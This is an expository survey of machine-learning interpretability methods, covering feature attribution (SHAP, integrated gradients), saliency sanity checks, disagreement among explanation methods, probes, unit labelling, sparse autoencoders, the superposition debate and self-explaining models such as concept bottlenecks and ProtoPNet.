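Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values the basis of SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods. SHAP stands in for an absent feature by averaging the model's output over the values that feature might have taken. They consider all methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from features that are present or absent, and they require three things:

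- The contributions, plus a constant, must add up to the output.
- An absent feature must get nothing.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its contribution must not fall.

Only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME with its usual settings does not satisfy them all, as its prediction of 2.5 for the toy picture shows. Lundberg and Lee also found how to weight the copies so that LIME's regression yields Shapley values. This is useful because an exact calculation covers every subset of the features, and thirty features have over a billion subsets.

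Like Shapley values, integrated gradients have a uniqueness proof, but it uses different axioms, and the two methods can give different results. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one of these answers "somewhat subjective".

Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline is a snowy picture without ears or a collar, which scores 1. With either method, snow now gets 0 and ears get 2. This correctly explains why the score is 3 instead of 1, just as 2 and 1 correctly explain why it is 3 instead of 0. A list of attributions is therefore incomplete without its baseline. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, so Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros. Such inputs may be unlike anything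 in the training data, so a change in the output could just mean that the network handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

Integrated gradients is designed to satisfy *implementation invariance*, an axiom requiring that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently they work inside. Gradients also satisfy it, as does any method that uses only inputs and outputs, including LIME, occlusion and SHAP in its general form. These methods describe how the output depends on the input, but they cannot show which steps the network took, so they provide much less than the execution trace to which Gilpin and colleagues compare them. Attribution to internal components, rather than input features, is an attempt to show those steps.

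### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it barely depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by erasing what Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, had learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end. After each step they made a new map and compared it with the original, partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. In a second check, they trained these smaller networks on shuffled labels until their predictions matched over 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised the shuffled labels and can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should look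 different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the ReLUs, failed because it gave nearly the same map even when the whole network was random. Combining it with Grad-CAM also failed.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of the bird in the test picture was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the correlation stayed high as long as the sign of the attributions was ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline stays visible whatever the gradients are because the formula multiplies them by the input. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained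 network, produces images strikingly similar to some salience maps. People see the outline of the object and assume that the network used it.

Defenders of these methods questioned the test. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), its results depend on the pictures used. In the paper's experiments, each picture contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps were clearly different from those of a random network. The method can therefore respond to what a network has learned, but the original result still stands for ordinary photographs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks with eight methods and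 found that, on images, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. The failures therefore seem to come from modifying gradients, not from using gradients in general.

Researchers still use the check and sometimes conclude too much when a method passes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new image model's maps changed a lot when its weights were randomised, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, so the check can only rule methods out.

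### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared little about the exact numbers, which they thought couldn't be compared between methods, and much more about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

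Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The most lenient, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. The strictest also requires the same rank and the same sign. They then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods:

- **Tables.** On a neural network trained on criminal records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some of the defendants, so the methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders.
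- **Text.** On a news classifier, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- **Images.** LIME and SHAP, which both worked with patches, had a rank correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, had one of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. On tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with the product of gradient and input, while methods from different pairs disagreed. This is expected if the first pair measures sensitivity to small changes and the second measures contributions to the score. In the toy network, 3 and 2 are both correct numbers for snow, but for different questions. However, users mostly don't choose a method by the question it answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen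 practitioners and researchers conflicting explanations of the same prediction, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that explanation methods agree more, with the developer setting how much they disagree. This may help developers who want explanations that don't confuse people. However, agreement is not evidence that the explanations are right, since two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

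### The impossibility theorems

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. For example, a loan applicant may read a positive attribution for income as a sign that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can be no better than random guessing when they are based on integrated gradients or SHAP.

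An attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't show how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Suppose a loan model's only feature is income, and it gives a score of 0 at the baseline income of 0 and 5 at the applicant's income of 50. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the two scores, so income gets an attribution of 5. The attribution is the same whether the score is rising, flat or falling at 50. If the score peaked at 40 and is falling at 50, a slightly higher income would lower the applicant's score.

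The general theorem concerns methods that are complete and *linear*. Linear here means that a feature which doesn't interact with any others gets the attribution it would get alone, so the one-feature trick also works in larger models. There are two further assumptions:

- The feature can vary within some interval around its present value, and the baseline gives some probability to nearby values outside that interval.
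- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size are.

Take any yes-or-no question about how the output behaves inside the interval, and any rule for answering it from the attribution. Let sensitivity be the chance of a correct "yes" and specificity the chance of a correct "no", each for the least favourable model. Then

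specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on these attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 and 0.5. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. For small enough changes, gradients always correctly show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, but they can fail for larger ones.

The theorem is about the worst case, and training may not produce networks like that, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each explanation method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the answers by varying the feature directly. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME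 sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The networks were small by current standards, and the tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, which is a disadvantage for methods that people usually read by region. Still, the results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in trained networks.

Another defence is that these methods were designed for a different purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend completeness for cases where the size of the score matters, such as a model that estimates insurance premiums. Dividing a premium among its causes is a reasonable goal, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that people do draw the inference the theorem rules out, even in serious settings. In one study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on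 the trial's result.

Their remedy is to run the model many times with the feature changed. They calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for a watermark of a few pixels but not for a whole photograph.

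### What a reader may conclude

An occlusion result is the safest to interpret because it comes directly from an experiment, in which this picture scored 3 points less without the snow. A gradient supports the same kind of statement only for very small changes. The Shapley value of 2 for snow is its share, under a particular rule, of the 3-point difference between this picture and a blank one. Removing the snow would still lower the score by 3 points, not 2.

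A proxy with a fidelity of 95% correctly predicts the network's output in about 19 of 20 cases like those in the test. The network may still compute its output differently from the proxy, and it may use features that the proxy's rules leave out. Changing a suspect feature and running the network again gives better evidence about discrimination, although other features may still carry the same information.

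If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have secured the loan, the lender can rerun the model with that income, without computing an attribution.

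## Explaining what layers, units and directions represent

A representation explanation describes the network itself, so it should also apply to new inputs. If a unit responds to snow, for example, it should do so in new photographs too, and researchers can reuse the label. Such labels are therefore an obvious basis for a global explanation. An explanation of one loan decision, by contrast, may be wrong for the next applicant, even though the same network makes both decisions.

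These explanations can also reveal information that doesn't affect a network's output. In the toy network, h3 records the collar, but testing the network only from outside could not reveal this because the wolf score never depends on the collar. The information matters if someone modifies the network, since a developer could make it react to collars by raising a single weight from zero, without training it to detect them.

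Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined language models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a low score on a test of that knowledge would not distinguish the two. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, identified a limited set of representations that a model can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning. When they measured and changed these representations, they found reasoning that did not appear in the model's output.

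### Testing what a layer contains

In a transfer test, researchers train a simple classifier for a new task on the activations of one layer, as Razavian and colleagues did with birds and scenes. If the classifier does well on unseen pictures, the layer holds information that the new task needs. Gilpin and colleagues report that layers from an object classifier also helped to detect attributes and locate objects. They call this reuse immensely important in practice because a developer with a new problem no longer needs a whole new dataset and network.

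Yosinski and colleagues measured how well a network's layers transfer to a new task. They trained networks on separate halves of the ImageNet classes, copied the first few layers of one into a new network for the other half, froze those layers and trained the rest. Early layers transferred with almost no loss of accuracy, while later ones did worse, partly because they were more specialised and partly because copying separated layers that had adapted to each other during training.

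A probe applies the same idea to one property at a time, such as whether a word is a plural noun. Let a be the list of activations in a layer. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property calculates

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Training adjusts only w and b, using labelled examples, and leaves the network alone. Researchers usually train one probe per layer and compare how accurate they are.

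Suppose someone trains a probe to detect pointed ears from h1, h2 and h3. The probe can be right on at most 75% of the eight possible pictures, because without snow the layer's values are the same whether or not there are ears. It can reach 100% on snowy pictures, so a researcher who had collected only those would wrongly conclude that the layer always records whether there are ears.

The probe would score 100% on all eight pictures if it were given the original three inputs. No layer can contain more information about the ears than the picture does, so when probes in a deep network get better from one layer to the next, the network has only made the information easier to read.

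A powerful probe may also learn the task itself. A large enough probe on raw pixels is just another image classifier, and its accuracy would not be evidence about the network. This is why most probes are linear. Hewitt and Liang added a control in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label. If a probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, it is probably memorising words. Even with good controls, a probe shows only that information is present. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses that information.

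### Labelling single units

The most direct way to find out what a unit responds to is to look for inputs that make it respond strongly. Gilpin and colleagues list three methods: searching a collection of real pictures, training a second network to generate pictures, and optimising a picture directly. Researchers usually call the last of these feature visualisation. It looks for the picture x that maximises

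aₖ(x) − λR(x)

where aₖ is the activation of unit k, R is a penalty for unnatural pictures, such as ones with harsh pixel noise, and λ sets its strength. The procedure starts from noise, computes the gradient of this quantity with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

Real pictures and optimised ones have different weaknesses. If a unit's top twenty photographs all show dogs on grass, the unit might respond to the dogs or to the grass. An optimised picture should contain only what raises the activation, but it may not resemble anything in the training data. The optimisation can also get stuck. For h1 in the toy network, a blank starting picture gives s + e − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Small changes to the picture leave the activation at 0, so the gradient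 is zero and the picture never changes.

Both methods also show only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, so a unit that responds very strongly to dogs and moderately to a hundred other things would look like a dog detector.

Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the viewer's impression with a score. It needs a set of pictures in which people have marked every pixel with the concepts it belongs to, such as "dog", "wheel" or "striped". For each unit k, the procedure is:

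1. Run all the pictures and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. In each picture x, mark the region Mₖ(x) where the activation, stretched to the picture's full size, exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare that region with the region L꜀(x) that people marked with concept c.

The comparison is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, summed over all pictures:

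IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

If the unit's region covers 300 pixels, the region people marked as "dog" covers 500, and the two share 200, the score is 200 divided by the combined area of 600, or 0.33. A unit that responds everywhere covers every dog but scores badly because the combined area is large. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a generous standard.

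The toy network has no pixels, but the same formula works if we count pictures. Over all eight, with "above zero" as the threshold, the scores are:

| Unit | Snow | Pointed ears | Collar | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Snow together with pointed ears |
| h2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Snow |
| h3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | Collar |

Units h2 and h3 get the right labels. For h1, "snow" and "pointed ears" tie, and both are wrong. The right label, "snow together with pointed ears", would score 1 but isn't in the list of concepts. This problem is hard to notice in a real network, because a unit with a middling score might be a poor detector of a listed concept or an excellent detector of one that isn't listed.

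### Finding directions

A concept activation vector is a direction in a layer's activation space that represents a concept chosen by a person. To find the direction for "stripes", researchers record the layer's activations for striped pictures and for random ones, then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side, so it is in effect the weight vector of a linear probe.

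The TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors") measures whether moving in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". Let g be the rest of the network, which turns the layer's activations a(x) into the class score. For each picture of a zebra, researchers calculate

S(x) = ∇g(a(x)) · v

which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move along v. Then

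TCAV = (zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra pictures)

The method covers more than representation. Besides the vector, which describes what a layer contains, it produces a score that describes how the output responds to that content, at least for small changes.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, not its size, so a small error in a concept's vector can change the score greatly. In the toy network, ∇g is (2, 1, 0) for every picture. The exact direction for the collar is (0, 0, 1), which gives S = 0 and a TCAV score of 0. But a vector trained on a limited sample might come out as (0.01, 0, 1), which gives S = 0.02 for every picture and a TCAV score of 1. Users therefore train many vectors for each concept against different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from those of vectors trained on random pictures alone.

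Sparse autoencoders don't need anyone to choose the concepts first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations a as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction, usually called a feature, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that feature in this input. Training minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

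The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises using many features. The columns of W_d must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this method to rewrite a layer of 512 units as more than 4,000 features, including separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

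The features still have to be labelled afterwards, usually by looking at the texts in which each one is strongest. The researcher also chooses λ and the number of features, and different choices give different sets of features. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no label. But the autoencoder can find concepts that nobody would have thought to probe for.

### Giving a role to an attention head or an expert

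An attention head is harder to label than a unit because it produces a list of numbers instead of one and moves information between positions. Researchers therefore examine which positions it attends to and how its output affects the model's predictions. To test whether a head connects pronouns to their nouns, for example, they run the model on many sentences and compare how much attention the head gives, from each pronoun, to the right noun and to other nouns at a similar distance. They then multiply the head's output by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts internal values into word scores, to find which words the head makes more likely.

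Attention weights alone are weak evidence of what a head does, since a head can give a word a lot of attention and add almost nothing to the stream. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token when their function doesn't apply to the input. A label for a head's role may also fit only the sentences it was based on. For example, a head that resolves pronouns in short stories might do something else in computer code.

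Some language models replace each feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A role assigned by counting the tokens an expert receives, such as "number expert" for one that gets mostly numbers, describes the router's decisions but not what the expert does with those tokens.

Labels for the units inside an expert have a related problem, because these units receive only the tokens the router sends them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that such units looked unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. But when the same tokens were sorted with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, in two models, the units looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens.

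### Superposition

Labeling a unit is useful only if the unit represents something coherent. Many units seem not to, and researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation for polysemantic units has been *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving the concepts directions that overlap slightly.

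Three concepts can share two units like this:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the multiplication gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and ReLU changes the −0.5s to 0. The two units therefore store three concepts without error when only one is present. If A and B are both present, the result for each is 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are present, they cancel out. But these errors are uncommon when each concept is rare. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more appear together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000.

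Neither unit has a sensible label here, because the first reacts to all three concepts and the second is positive for B and negative for C. A sparse autoencoder would do better because the penalty in its loss is lower for the three concepts' directions than for the two units. Describing B with the two units takes 0.5 of one and 0.87 of the other, a total of 1.37, while describing it with its own direction takes 1.

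Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise. The simplest is that the concepts are at right angles to each other but not lined up with the units. If A were (1, 1) and B were (1, −1), both units would react to both concepts even though there are only two concepts for two units. The other two are concepts that do not correspond to directions, and representations made by composition without separate features.

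Many researchers still work on the assumption of superposition. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the view that each unit contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. They add that even a perfect list of features would not be enough, because the features interact through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Two features that never occur together can therefore appear to have a strong connection, and someone reading the weights might mistake this side effect of compression for part of the model's reasoning.

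### The case for reading units directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread their main evidence for superposition. Part of that evidence was a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image classifier InceptionV1. A car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog units, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later unit uses that combination of units, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

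The most famous polysemantic unit, also in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape that both share.

He also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes to architectural problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, he finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser concepts, with one unit for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Superposition suggests that they should instead mix unrelated concepts more, since they have less room. This is good evidence that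 image classifiers don't have to mix unrelated concepts when they are short of space.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to *recursive generalisation*, in which a unit starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things during training. One language-model unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained unit might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

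Almost any two things have something in common. If a V shape is enough to unite cats and cars, a determined researcher could probably find a link between most combinations of things a unit responds to. Tracking how a unit develops during training is a fairer test, because arbitrary packing would let the unit start responding to something unrelated to what it already detects, while recursive generalisation requires a connecting step at each stage. Cammarata reports such steps everywhere he has looked, including in the least legible units he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1.

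### Poles and percentages

In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A *pole* is one sign, positive or negative, of a unit's activation. In a ReLU network there is only one pole, since activations cannot be negative. Many recent language models use gated units instead:

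activation = SiLU(gate) × up

Both "gate" and "up" are weighted sums of the stream, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation can be negative because "up" can be negative. The unit multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the stream. When the activation is negative, the unit therefore adds a multiple of −w, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive activation.

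Counting poles is reasonable but more lenient than counting units, because a unit with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two successes. If 90% of poles had one main job and the two poles of a unit were independent, both poles would have one main job in only about 81% of units.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number is uncertain. It depends on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore. For example, one unit's strong activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weak ones extend to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. The number also depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages do. The tools also make mistakes. Some of the *Titanic* unit's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. Cammarata estimates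 that the share that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%, based on strong activations in smaller samples that he examined more closely.

He contrasts these results with two from 2023. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which produced the 4,000 features, a person rated the interpretability of a small one-layer model's units and the autoencoder's features. The median unit scored 0 out of 14, and the median feature scored 12. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to describe each unit of another and then predict the unit's activations from the description. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of units were interpretable.

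| Work | Model | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023 | One-layer model | A person's rating of the median unit | 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Units interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because the models differ, the newer tools are much better, and the standard has changed from predicting activations to judging whether a pole has one main function. To separate the effects of these differences, someone would have to apply the same test to old and new models.

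### Testing whether the labels predict anything

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, concede that calling a unit polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept. They therefore ask mainly what a unit does in the computation, and whether a short description can predict it. They studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in three ways:

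- **Removing weak activations.** They set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every pass through the model, and its loss, the measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a unit's influence comes from its highest and lowest 3% of activations.
- **Grouping by function.** For a unit's important activations, they traced which earlier units drove it and which later ones used its output, then clustered the results into "modes". Most units had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One unit for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.
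- **Predicting from descriptions.** AI agents experimented on units and wrote descriptions, which a separate model used to predict activations. It could tell passages that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. A unit that responds to "the 1%" in arguments about wealth would pass with the vague description "inequality". A harder test in the same paper replaced a unit's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, token by token. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the unit as the best possible replacement of this kind could. Agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to explain if the descriptions are plausible but wrong. Tigges and colleagues still find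 some units genuinely polysemantic.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward units describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. This weakens one argument for autoencoders. If the finding holds, an autoencoder's reconstruction errors are worth accepting only if its features have clearer labels than the units do.

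### Replies to the essay

According to the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's point could hold even if each unit had a clear meaning, because a person can understand individual units without understanding what they compute together.

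The number of units that models must keep supports Hilton's view. inneratom-ai measured how many units each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading that many labels at one per second would take more than three days for a single token. The post also recalculated Tigges and colleagues' figure for Goodfire's model, which had left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active units under Tigges and colleagues' rule, not 7.8%.

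testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the problem of the winter photographs. A label that works on ordinary text may fail on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, or on prompts designed to defeat its safety training. People want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in exactly such cases, so these are the texts on which the labels most need testing.

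*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also supports Cammarata, by looking at what a unit adds to the stream instead of what activates it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely in response to both a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of John's Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the unit looks polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not rule out units that add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

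Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what a unit adds. The J-lens translates activations inside the model into words the model is disposed to produce. It relies on gradients averaged over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version discards most of these noisy positions. Errors in the lens could make a unit look cleaner or messier than it is.

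The two sides may partly be describing different places in the model. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) predicts something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward units. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the stream, because every layer has to use it and a stream with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other. If Linsefors is right, researchers can label feed-forward units directly but will still need probes or autoencoders for the stream.

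Even with clean units, training a probe would still be the better choice for someone who already knows what to look for and has examples of it. Shone and Dunlap selected units by their labels and used them to detect harmful text without further training. The units generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

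## Models that state their own reasons

The methods described so far explain a finished network from outside. A self-explaining model supplies an explanation along with its answer. The best argument for such models is that the reasons are already part of the system, so nobody has to reconstruct them afterwards with a proxy that may use different steps or a salience map that may not depend on the network.

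This argument holds only if the answer depends on the explanation. Some networks must first compute something readable and then derive the answer from that alone. Others produce a text that has no effect on the answer, so the text could be false without making the model less accurate. Gilpin and colleagues put both designs in the same class.

### Concepts between the picture and the answer

A *concept bottleneck model* first scores the input on a list of concepts that people have chosen, then computes the answer from those scores alone:

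c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here x is the picture, g is usually a deep network, and f is something simpler, such as a weighted sum. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues graded arthritis from knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, and identified bird species using attributes such as wing colour. These models were as accurate as an ordinary network on the X-rays, but on the birds the best of them was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with about 17.5% for an ordinary network.

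In a bottleneck version of the toy wolf network, g would detect snow (s) and pointed ears (e) in the pixels, and f would be y = 2·max(0, s + e − 1) + s. If g misclassified a dog's folded ears as pointed in a snowy picture, the score would be 3. Anyone who noticed the error could set e to 0, and the score would fall to 1. Koh and colleagues tried this on the X-rays, and correcting two concepts per picture reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

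The bottleneck doesn't explain how g finds pointed ears. It can also leak information that is not on the list, because concept scores are usually fractions and g can learn to encode extra information in them. Suppose g gave snowy pictures a snow score of 1 if the animal had no collar and 0.9 if it had one. f could then lower the wolf score for animals with collars, while someone reading the concepts would see only a high snow score. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues describe this problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents most leakage but may reduce accuracy, especially if the list lacks concepts that the task needs.

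Prototype networks don't need a list of concepts. They compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. In ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), a prototype is the activation for one patch of a training picture, such as the red head of a particular woodpecker. For each patch of a new picture, the network measures the distance d between the patch's activation and the prototype, then computes

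similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and a weighted sum of these gives the score for each species. On photographs of birds, this cost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

The sum is exactly what the network computes, but "looks like" means only that two activations are close together. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary image compression, which people hardly notice, could change the similarities considerably. A viewer may see two red heads when the network is matching something else.

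### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, who worked on ProtoPNet, made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equal to the model and make the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user usually cannot tell which. She concludes that for decisions such as bail, courts should use a model that people can read.

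The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and convictions. Her example is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest in three cases:

- The defendant is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
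- The defendant has more than three previous offences.

On data from Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts used. Rudin expects similar results elsewhere because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The list may not be fair, since it treats young men differently from young women, but a lawyer can see that and object.

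The argument is strong for tables but weaker for photographs and text, where the raw features are pixels and tokens and no short rule list performs nearly as well as a neural network. Its first step also assumes that an explanation replaces the model. An occlusion result explains much less, but it can be entirely correct about the one change it describes. A model of a readable type can also be too complex to read in practice, as a list of ten thousand rules would be. Schwalbe and Finzel say that interpretable models need no further method to explain them, unless their structure is too complex for the person concerned.

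### Language models with readable parts

Some researchers have tried to build language models whose working parts are readable. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives every word in the vocabulary several fixed "sense vectors", which don't depend on the surrounding text. To predict the word after position i, the model computes

o(i) = Σⱼ Σₗ α(l, i, j) · Cₗ(xⱼ)

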